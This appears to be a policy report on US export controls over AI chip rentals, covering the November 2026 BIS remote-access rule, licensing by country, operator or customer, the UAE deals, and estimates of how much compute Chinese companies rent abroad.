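BIS gave data centres that supplied more than the threshold to restricted companies before the rule until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence to continue or "face future export restrictions". If the Beijing company's rental had started on 1 November 2026, it would end on 30 January 2027, before the deadline. A year-long contract from the same date would need a licence to continue past the deadline.

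According to WilmerHale, this provision has a gap because BIS does not identify which existing prohibition an operator would violate by continuing to serve the same customers with the same chips. The threat of future restrictions may matter more than whether current rules prohibit this, at least to an operator that hopes to buy newer chips.

### The exception for recommender systems

Restricted companies may rent any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system" if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as online shops and social media apps do. BIS made this exception because it considers that they do not pose the same threat to national security as other advanced AI.

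The exception covers only systems that a company designs and uses exclusively for this purpose. Under it, a Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to decide which shoes to show each visitor. If the retailer used some of them to run a chatbot that wrote shoe descriptions, the exception would no longer apply, because it excludes systems that generate new content. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) reports the same exclusion for systems that incorporate generative models.

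That boundary may be hard to enforce. A retailer could use its rented chips for recommendations during the day and train a language model on them at night, and the operator would largely have to trust the retailer's account of how it used them.

### Hard cases

If the Beijing company rents its thousand chips in Virginia instead of Malaysia, Section 744.24 does not apply, because nobody has exported the chips and an in-country transfer has to take place in a foreign country. The rule therefore leaves out the United States, which has most of the world's known AI supercomputer performance. The House bill would fill this gap because it covers a foreign person's remote use of items subject to the export regulations, which include items inside the United States. The US government could inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia, but inspection alone would not give BIS the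 power to require a licence.

The rule also applies to American operators abroad. If a US hyperscaler ran the Malaysian site, the exclusion for US-headquartered recipients would let the chips into Malaysia, but the hyperscaler would still need a licence to give the Beijing company access to more than 12 million TPP.

The Beijing company might also hire an independent Singapore laboratory to rent the thousand chips, train a model to the company's specification and send it the finished weights. The Beijing company would never log in to a chip. BIS still intends section 744.24 to cover this case, because it applies to computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. Holland & Knight report that BIS includes customers that train models for such a company, take part in training them, or provide it with models.

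The words about providing models could cover a surprisingly wide range of rentals. Suppose the laboratory trains a model for its own purposes and only later sells a copy to the Beijing company. It would be odd to say the data centre had rented out the chips for that company if it had no reason to expect the sale, but the connection would be much stronger if the laboratory had already signed the sale contract. A sensible reading would consider what the parties knew during the rental, but operators will probably want BIS to confirm this.

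Use of a finished model is the least settled case. Under the 2014 opinion, a person who uses software in the cloud without downloading it does not receive an export of that software, but the chips running it can still be for that person's benefit. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule requires a licence when customers use remote access to supply models to restricted entities. A model service that runs on rented chips in Malaysia and sells answers to Chinese companies might therefore fall under the rule.

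Whether a service passes the threshold depends largely on how BIS counts its computing power. If restricted companies send 2 per cent of the service's requests and BIS counts 2 per cent of its chips, the service would need about 37,900 H100s to pass. If BIS counts the entire cluster, 758 H100s and a single restricted customer could be enough. The proportional method fits the idea of a "significant volume" much better, since counting the entire cluster might mean that a developer needs a licence because of one customer's occasional questions.

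The government has already tried another way to restrict access to models, using export controls aimed at military-intelligence users. IAPS describes a letter from the Commerce Secretary that cited these controls and told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. It was unclear whether answering a foreigner's questions counted as exporting a model, but Anthropic shut off access, apparently in case it did.

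### Does BIS have the authority?

The case against BIS comes largely from the government's own past statements. The 2018 Act gives the executive branch power over exports, reexports, in-country transfers and certain activities of US persons, but does not list remote access. WilmerHale says BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the extra power. In his office's announcement, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), Senator Dave McCormick says BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train AI models by accessing advanced chips. The announcement gives the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent an advanced cluster in an overseas data centre, which is almost exactly what section 744.24 now covers.

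The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can answer that the bill would let it license remote access itself, while the rule requires a licence for shipping or transferring hardware. Under the rule, the remote customer matters only because of what the hardware will be used for. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". A senator's opinion does not determine what powers BIS has, and Congress may propose a statute to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

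This answer works best for new shipments. If an exporter knows that a Malaysian data centre is buying a thousand chips to rent to a Beijing company, a licence requirement looks much like BIS's other end-use controls. The power to block an export would mean little if an exporter could get around it by selling the same chips to a company that rents them to the blocked customer.

The case for treating rental as an export is less convincing when the chips don't move. A foreign operator may have bought its chips lawfully, kept them in the same building and signed a new customer. BIS says that this change of use is itself a transfer. WilmerHale says the rule appears to extend BIS's authority to services that non-US firms provide, and finds it unclear whether the statute supports all of it. A court could uphold the control on new shipments but reject the one on chips already in place.

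The requirement for existing services has an even weaker legal basis, because there may be neither a shipment nor a change of use. BIS can probably refuse future exports to an operator that ignores the February deadline, but that doesn't give it the power to forbid the current service. An operator therefore has a strong reason to apply for a licence rather than challenge the requirement in court if it plans to buy Nvidia's next chips, and much less reason if it is content with the chips it has.

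## Export rules that rely on trusted data-centre operators

A government that has trouble regulating a foreign data centre can instead try to choose who runs it. Since January 2025, US export rules have repeatedly made it easier for trusted operators, meaning data-centre firms that qualify through vetting or nationality, to get chips. The rules have come to rely less on vetting and more on nationality. An American cloud firm can now send H100s to its own site in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need for the same chips.

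### Selling chips or renting them out

Suppose a Malaysian bank wants 1,000 H100s to train its own models. The US government could let the bank buy them, or let an American cloud firm install them in Malaysia and rent them to the bank. The bank gets the same computation either way, but in the second case it never owns the hardware.

Renting chips to the bank looks better than selling them if the government might later change its mind. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. If the bank buys the chips and they last four years, it will get about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from them, even if Washington learns something about the bank that would have stopped the sale. If the bank rents and the operator cuts it off after six months, it will get about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth as much. The operator also has records of the bank's use, and the bank cannot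 resell chips that are in the operator's data centre.

Heim and colleagues value rental for these reasons, and Egan and Heim applied similar reasoning to Chinese customers when they opposed a complete ban.

The case against renting is that a customer can train a model, download the weights and no longer need the chips. BIS cited this danger in November 2026, when it warned that companies could use remote computing power to train and run models for military and intelligence work. Senators McCormick and Wyden had made a similar argument for their bill on remote access. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS had also said in May 2025 that an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a model trained on its chips would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another arms-embargoed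 country.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they compare renting with different alternatives. Supporters of renting usually compare it with selling, and renting leaves the government with more control. Critics compare it with refusing the customer altogether, and renting provides computing power that a refusal would withhold. Renting therefore makes sense for the Malaysian bank, which would otherwise be a reasonable buyer. It is much harder to defend for a company that the government would never allow to buy the chips, especially one that wants to train a model rather than run a service that needs chips every day.

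The benefit of keeping the chips under the operator's control also depends on where the data centre is. A host government could seize it or order its staff to serve a particular customer, and the American owner could do little to stop this at the time. One precaution is to limit how many chips a trusted operator may place in any one country, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

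The Biden administration announced this rule a week before it left office. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes three groups of countries, usually called tiers:

- A set of allies and partners could receive advanced chips without applying for a licence.
- Arms-embargoed countries, including China, faced a presumption of denial for any quantity.
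- Every other country had an allocation. BIS would presume approval until the country's imports reached the allocation, then refuse further applications.

Small orders did not count towards the allocation. Each customer could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year this way, so the Malaysian bank could have bought its thousand without a licence.

A firm that wanted to build large data centres could apply to become a "validated end user", which BIS would vet once instead of licensing each export. BIS split an existing scheme for data centres into universal and national status. Universal status would let a firm build anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. It was for companies with high security standards and headquarters in the top tier, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). National status was open to firms from any country not under an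 arms embargo, but it covered only specified locations and limited the firm's capacity in each country. That limit was separate from the host country's allocation, so a vetted Malaysian operator would not have had to compete with other importers for a share of Malaysia's chips.

Operators with universal status had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. They could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country, and American operators had to keep at least half of their chips in the United States. For an American operator with a million chips, the limits work out as follows:

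| Location | Limit |
|---|---|
| United States | At least 500,000 |
| United States and the specified allies combined | At least 750,000 |
| All other countries combined | At most 250,000 |
| Any one of those other countries | At most 70,000 |

The operator would have needed sites in at least four of the other countries to place all 250,000. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries.

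Because the limits were percentages, larger firms could place more chips abroad. An operator would have needed about 14,300 chips worldwide to place 1,000 in Malaysia under its universal status. Google, which had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could have placed roughly 350,000 there at the same percentage. A smaller firm could have tried for national status or an ordinary licence, but could not have used universal status to specialise in South-East Asia.

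Most of this never took effect. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS says it never enforced the rule, which is true of the tiers and the vetting scheme. In July 2026, however, BIS announced that it would rely on the rule's worldwide licence requirement for one destination, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), because it was moving the UAE out of the country groups that the older requirement covered.

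The November 2026 rule made the rescission formal. Holland & Knight report that it removed the country tiers, the allowance for small orders and the whole validated end-user authorisation for data centres. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), this preserves its jurisdiction over advanced chips that go into foreign products. BIS can therefore still set terms for operators abroad.

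### The five-country licence

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, rather than using worldwide tiers. BIS says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips might end up with companies not allowed to have them. The requirement applies whatever the chips are for. The Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

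The exclusion for American recipients covers companies headquartered in the United States and foreign companies with a US ultimate parent. According to WilmerHale, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report with detailed information about the products. Neither WilmerHale nor A&O Shearman mentions any other condition, so American operators appear to face neither the 7 per cent cap nor the security standards that came with universal status in 2025.

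A separate requirement, section 744.24, applies to large rentals to restricted customers and has no exception for sites abroad that American firms run. For a data centre in Malaysia that rents out 1,000 H100s, the two requirements combine like this:

| Operator | Customer | Five-country licence? | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian | Malaysian bank | Yes | No |
| Malaysian | Beijing company | Yes | Yes |
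| American | Malaysian bank | No, but monthly reports | No |
| American | Beijing company | No, but monthly reports | Yes |

The table shows how the exclusion favours renting out chips over selling them. An exporter needs a licence to sell the Malaysian bank a thousand chips, but no licence is needed if the bank rents them from an American operator in the same city. BIS describes the measure as a response to diversion, and it may well help with that, but it also gives every Malaysian customer a reason to rent from an American company.

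A Malaysian operator could get the same treatment by selling itself to an American company, because the exclusion depends on the ultimate parent. The sale would bring the operator more firmly within US jurisdiction, but would not by itself improve its physical security or its checks on customers.

### The United Arab Emirates and the Gulf deals

The UAE's terms depend on names as well as nationality. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into a group that it generally reserves for close allies. It kept the licence requirement for AI chips but exempted a list of approved recipients. BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) approves:

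- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors;
- two technology companies based in the UAE, G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries.

G42 and Core42 will have to apply again to keep their status unless they "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. The status of American companies on the list does not expire. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS classifies companies by where they are headquartered, so moving their headquarters to the United States would presumably count.

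Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS considers the applicant's ability to comply and its record. This resembles vetting, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "undefined". A company outside the list can still get chips under an ordinary licence, and A&O Shearman report a presumption of approval for such licences.

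The exemption applies only when the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the shipment) and "all end users" are on the list. If companies that rent chips from Amazon counted as end users, Amazon could rent its licence-free chips in the UAE to hardly anyone, which can't be what BIS wants. "End users" probably means companies that receive the hardware. But in the November rule BIS calls a tenant that uses more than half of a site's compute a "remote end user", so a data centre with one dominant tenant would be wise to ask BIS whether that tenant counts. The five-country exclusion is looser, since Morrison Foerster describe it as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users".

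BIS gives several reasons for trusting the UAE, including its military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent diversion. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also links the licence-free chips to a cooperation framework of May 2025 and says the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Those investments may benefit the United States, but they don't show how carefully G42 checks its customers.

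The Gulf deals also include direct sales to foreign operators. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi company, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each GB300 counts as one chip at 54,000 TPP, each approval covers the equivalent of about 119,000 H100s. The controls on restricted customers still apply, so the United States now depends partly on G42 and Humain to know who is using this computing power.

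The US programme to promote AI exports, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, could also affect the choice of operators. Under the order, groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services and models, and the Commerce Department selects which to support. A foreign government that accepts a package including an American cloud firm in effect also accepts that firm as the operator of the chips.

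### Licensing by country, operator or customer

These rules mix three designs, which differ in what the government learns, who does the work and who gains in the market.

| Licence by | Example | What the government learns | Who does most of the work | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | The five-country licence, without its exclusion | Who is importing chips, and how many | Exporters and BIS | Puts every operator in the country at a disadvantage |
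| Operator | Universal status in 2025; the UAE list | Whatever it requires operators to disclose | The operator when it applies, and BIS if it checks afterwards | Favours approved operators over their rivals |
| End customer | Controls on companies with Chinese headquarters | Who owns or controls the customer | Chip sellers and data centres | Treats operators alike, but costs small ones more per customer |

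Licensing by operator needs the fewest decisions. Suppose ten operators in a hypothetical country receive 100 shipments of chips a year and serve 2,000 customers, of whom 40 rent large clusters. A country licence could mean 100 applications, one for each shipment, while an operator scheme needs ten approvals. A customer scheme might need 40 licensing decisions, but the operators would have to check the ownership of all 2,000 customers if several small rentals to restricted companies can together exceed the threshold, as they can under section 744.24.

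Each operator approval also matters more than a shipment approval. In the example, about 1 per cent of the year's chips go to the wrong place if BIS wrongly approves one shipment, compared with about 10 per cent if it wrongly approves one of the ten operators. Nobody might check that operator again until something goes wrong. A sensible operator scheme would therefore use some of the time it saves for later inspections.

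The official estimates of paperwork are surprisingly small. BIS expected its UAE changes to prevent about 50 licence applications a year, for chips and other controlled goods, and to save 25 hours and $950. It estimated that an application takes about half an hour to submit, while a submission under a licence exception takes an hour and a half on average. Operators evidently care less about the paperwork than about how long BIS takes to decide and whether it might refuse, and the estimate leaves out both.

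The monthly reports for American operators give BIS less information than it might seem. They show how many chips Amazon is sending to Malaysia, but not who will rent them. Rules based on the end customer come closer to identifying the renters, because exporters have to find out who owns the customer. But what exporters learn, including their records of a data centre's customer checks, stays in company files unless they apply for a licence or BIS asks for it. The list of remote users that BIS required in January 2026 for some chip exports to China is more useful to the government because applicants submit it at the start.

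Customer licensing best serves the aim of denial, since it targets the companies the government wants to stop. It is also the control most likely to fail when a customer hides its owners behind a shell company. A country licence is cruder, but it limits how many chips enter a market even when nobody can tell who the customers are. That is a decent reason to use both, as the November rule does. The case for adding an exemption based on the operator's nationality is weaker, because a shell company can deceive an American operator too.

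### Whether the rules enlarge the firms they rely on

Favouring American operators should increase their share of the five countries' markets. A Malaysian customer that needs chips next month will prefer a supplier that doesn't have to wait for a licence, and lenders will probably see less risk in a data centre whose chips are certain to arrive. The size of the advantage depends on how quickly BIS grants licences to everyone else. The requirement took effect only on 19 November 2026, so there is no useful evidence yet.

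A larger American share would not necessarily mean a larger share for the three biggest firms. CoreWeave qualifies for the five-country exclusion on the same terms as Amazon, and so would an American start-up with one small data centre. The UAE list favours large firms much more clearly, since it names all five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, while CoreWeave would have to apply. The percentage limits of 2025 would also have helped firms that already had large fleets.

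The effect on worldwide concentration is probably small for now. Even if American companies took over every AI supercomputer outside the United States and China, the share of performance within reach of US law would rise only from the earlier estimate of around 80 per cent to about 85 per cent. The five countries account for only part of that difference. But Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand are among the fastest-growing cloud markets, so the exclusion could affect who builds new data centres much more than it affects current concentration.

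The Gulf approvals could reduce the American share, because G42 and Humain could become large operators. However, if G42 moves its headquarters to the United States to keep its status, it will add to that share.

A shift to American operators gives BIS more visibility, since it gets monthly reports on their chips and can question their headquarters directly. But the shift also makes the exclusion harder to withdraw. If American firms came to run most of Malaysia's AI data centres, BIS could not suspend their privileges over poor customer checks without delaying new capacity for Malaysian banks and universities that had done nothing wrong.

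BIS could get much of the same benefit with less effect on competition by vetting any operator willing to meet its standards. The national status of 2025 was roughly such a scheme, with a limit on size. Since its repeal, a well-run Malaysian data centre has had no comparable way to earn the treatment an American one gets automatically.

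## Computing power available outside the largest firms

Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have rented them from Oracle, neoclouds and small operators in South-East Asia. Most of these rentals appear to have been lawful until November 2026. The most likely estimates put the total at about 0.7 million to 1 million H100-equivalents, or 3 to 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. Cloud firms don't publish how much of this they supply, so the evidence on whether restricted customers rented from the largest firms or from others comes mostly from company filings and press reports.

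### The rentals on record

The early reports, from 2024, are about American firms. Osawa and Holmes found in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers, including AI start-ups, Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Data Center Dynamics reported in *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle inside the United States.

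Some customers bought very little computing power. Shenzhen University used an intermediary to get an Amazon cloud account with A100 and H100 chips, and spent about $28,000 on it (3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*). At a few dollars per chip-hour, that pays for perhaps ten H100s for a month. Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts at least eleven Chinese state-linked bodies that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

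Later deals were much larger, and several involved little-known firms. Aolani, a cloud firm that investors set up in late 2023, has leased H100s in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a plan to add about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, worth around $2.5 billion. Aolani had roughly $100 million of hardware at the time, so it was planning to grow about 25-fold, largely for one customer. By late November 2026, some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project, and ByteDance was considering dropping it, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

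The Carnegie Endowment reports that Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips.

The British neocloud Nscale has contracts with ByteDance and Tencent. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale rented 2,304 chips in Norway to Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring brought in 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US share listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. A lender required monitoring of how the chips were used, so it may have known more about the rental than the US government did. Tencent has agreed to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips at an Indonesian site that Nscale expects to finish in early 2027 (Hindustan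 Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*).

The biggest contract was Tencent's with Oracle, for about 100,000 chips in South-East Asia over five years at an estimated $7 billion. At that price, about $1.60 per chip-hour, the Beijing company in the running example would pay roughly $3.5 million to use its thousand chips for 90 days. Oracle cancelled the contract after US officials raised concerns, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not immediately verify (Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026)).

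The table converts these deals into H100-equivalents using each chip's total processing performance (TPP). It also compares them with the November 2026 remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP. The Oracle row assumes chips at least as fast as the H100.

| Customer and supplier | Place | Chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
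| Tencent, Oracle | South-East Asia | 100,000 | 100,000 or more | 132 or more | Reportedly cancelled |
| ByteDance, Aolani | Malaysia | 36,000 B200 | 82,000 | 108 | In doubt |
| Tencent, Japanese cloud | Not reported | 15,000 B200 | 34,000 | 45 | Signed December 2025 |
| Tencent, Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300 | 20,000 | 27 | Site due early 2027 |
| ByteDance, Nscale | Norway | 2,304 B200 | 5,200 | 7 | In use |

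The five add up to about 240,000 H100-equivalents. Without the deals that were cancelled, in doubt or waiting for a building, only about 39,000 remain. Headlines about signed contracts can therefore mislead readers about how much computing power Chinese companies are using at any one time.

### Lawful rentals and alleged smuggling

The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* describes a review in which the enforcement arm of BIS drew up two lists, one of countries with black markets that move chips physically into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. When the review began, smuggling chips was a crime, but renting them for remote use was generally legal.

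The rentals in the table were legal as most people in the industry understood the law. BIS had said for years that selling computing capacity was not an export, and ByteDance was not on the Entity List. Nvidia told reporters that the export rules allowed clouds outside controlled countries "by design".

BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule makes some of these deals look legally riskier. If the rule always covered chips for a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power, suppliers of a site built mainly for ByteDance may have needed a licence. Spring accounts for 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue. That share gives suppliers reason to check whether the rule applied, but it does not settle the question, because the test is based on the use of a site's computing power rather than a firm's revenue.

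The best-known smuggling allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore-based neocloud. It started in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed leased chips to Chinese companies, and the US Justice Department is investigating whether it also broke export rules (Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). On 24 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed and six related entities to its trade blacklist. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* reports that the US government cited a "significant risk" that the three entities listed under Malaysia were involved in diverting hardware, which falls well short of proof. Megaspeed says it takes its compliance obligations extremely seriously.

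Free Malaysia Today also reports that two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed's founder. Such a link would not prove that Megaspeed supplied the chips. In late 2025, The Information reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, these were shipped into China from data centres in South-East Asia.

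Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undiscovered cases.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Two estimates of rented compute appeared in the first half of 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a median of about 1.03 million H100-equivalents and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range to produce a distribution of totals. The inputs were ranges for known clusters that Chinese companies use abroad and a multiplier for unreported rentals. The most uncertain input was a ByteDance cluster that Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia.

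King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets bounds instead. For the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and removes those that Chinese customers could not have rented:

- Sales to China and to companies without a cloud business bring the total down to about 16 million.
- The compute that leading US developers use brings it down to about 11 million.
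- A closer look at the smaller buyers leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent commercially.

The lower bound, 670,000, comes from press reports of actual rentals. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. The upper bound is the total available on the market, so the true figure would reach it only if Chinese companies rented every available chip.

Malaysia's data-centre capacity provides a rough check on these numbers. People in the industry estimate that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. If an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts, that half, 700 megawatts, could power 560,000 H100s. The figure could be too high, because some of the capacity certainly runs ordinary servers, or too low, because newer chips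 do more work per kilowatt. Still, it suggests that a total in the high hundreds of thousands across all countries is plausible.

ChinaTalk also reports that a separate calculation, based on how much compute Chinese AI services need, gives nearly the same total for all of China's compute as its own count of chips, 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement is only limited support for the total because the demand-based estimate is sensitive to the share of chips assumed to be working at a given moment. ChinaTalk acknowledges that changing that share by one percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. The comparison also doesn't check how much of the total is rented.

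According to ChinaTalk's figures, renting adds about 56 per cent to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China and supplies more than twice as much compute as smuggling. With Epoch AI's higher median estimate for smuggling, renting supplies about one and a half times as much. The ranges for renting and smuggling overlap, so smuggling could supply more than renting.

### Nvidia's limit on Chinese business

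On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling its data-centre partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia had been giving the instruction verbally since the summer and that it applied worldwide. The instruction covers future contracts but not existing ones. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when AFP asked (*Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, Yeni Şafak).

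Limiting the share of chips each provider can rent to Chinese customers is a weak way to deny them compute. Suppose a neocloud rents 2,000 of its 3,000 chips, or 67 per cent, to Chinese customers. If it buys another 1,082 chips from Nvidia and rents them all to Europeans, the Chinese share falls to 49 per cent, but Chinese customers still have 2,000 chips.

Nvidia's limit also lets larger providers do more business with Chinese companies. A firm with a million chips could rent 490,000 of them to Chinese companies and still comply, while the November rule requires a licence above 757 H100s in any one data centre or linked group. A provider could also comply with Nvidia's limit but violate the 2023 rule as BIS reads it. If it filled one site entirely with Chinese customers and another with Americans, the first site would fail BIS's 50 per cent test.

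The instruction probably helps most by making providers identify their Chinese customers, since they cannot calculate their Chinese share otherwise. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia also requires some know-your-customer information. Small clouds have good reason to cooperate because they need Nvidia's next chips. Concentration in chipmaking therefore gives Nvidia leverage over firms far outside the big three clouds.

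Nvidia used the same leverage more forcefully after the remote-access rule took effect. It told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping its servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. One cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for the new licence "while the 90-day clock is ticking". Such a halt is much harder to get around than a limit on revenue shares, but it also stops chips from reaching customers who have nothing to do with China.

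### Malaysia's disclosure plans

Malaysia's government knows little about the rental of AI chips on its territory. It does not license AI chip imports or require data centres to disclose their end users. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to take American AI chips out of the country. This rule can catch smugglers, but it doesn't cover rentals, because a chip can be rented without crossing the border.

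Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that the government wanted a law to monitor data centres. The law would require companies planning to build them to disclose who operates each facility, where it is and how many GPUs they are bringing in (bdnews24's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). He later said that the duty would apply only to GPUs under US export controls and that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China, though it expects to collect customer information under the new requirements (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*). The Digital Ministry expects a data-centre bill to reach Parliament in 2027.

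The requirements would also cover electricity use, which could help detect smuggling. A thousand H100s and their servers draw about 1.25 megawatts when busy. If an operator declares a thousand chips at a site that never draws more than half a megawatt, many of the chips are either idle or elsewhere. But electricity use would reveal little about who was renting the chips, because it would be much the same for a Malaysian bank as for a Beijing company.

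Customer names will be harder to collect. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, points out that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. He adds that colocation operators may not know who uses the computing power, because they supply only the building, power and cooling for a tenant's own machines. In the running example, the colocation operator might know the tenant that owns the thousand chips, the tenant would know the Singapore subsidiary that rents them, and only the subsidiary might be able to name its parent in Beijing. A disclosure law that covered only colocation operators would miss the link to the parent, which is the information that matters to BIS.

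### Chinese clouds on Chinese chips

A restricted company can also use a Chinese cloud with Chinese chips, which checks on foreign rentals don't cover. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chipmakers supplied the equivalent of about 904,000 H100s (range 560,000 to 1.1 million). Huawei's Ascend chips, about 1.25 million of them, account for more than three quarters of this computing power. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller firms make most of the rest.

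These figures use the chips' advertised speed. Chinese chips may deliver less in practice, partly because developers have more experience with Nvidia's software, and ChinaTalk calls their real performance an open question. The financing and construction of foreign clusters suggest that Chinese companies also doubt the chips' performance. According to CNA, China's leading laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia's processors for their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training.

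China has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to 3DTested's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*. Business Standard reports that officials in Guangdong, where Tencent has its headquarters, also visited the company around the time of the Oracle deal and asked it to support Chinese chips. Chinese government pressure and American controls therefore both discourage foreign rentals, although for opposite reasons. If rentals fall in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the November rule contributed.

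Domestic chips have not ended China's compute shortage. *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article based on visits to several leading Chinese AI companies, concludes that a lack of compute is holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Other estimates in this report put OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and all of China at about 2.8 million, but the Chinese total also has to serve surveillance, recommendations and other uses. The persistent shortage suggests that American controls are denying China some compute, even with large leaks.

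### Distant sites and frugal training

Chinese companies seem able to do large training runs on a single large rented cluster abroad, although ChinaTalk argues that latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, probably keeps them from using rented chips abroad for such runs. A developer in Beijing can send data to Malaysia once and let the chips there exchange results among themselves. Carnegie Endowment says that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia. Latency matters a great deal if a company tries to combine small clusters in different countries into one training run.

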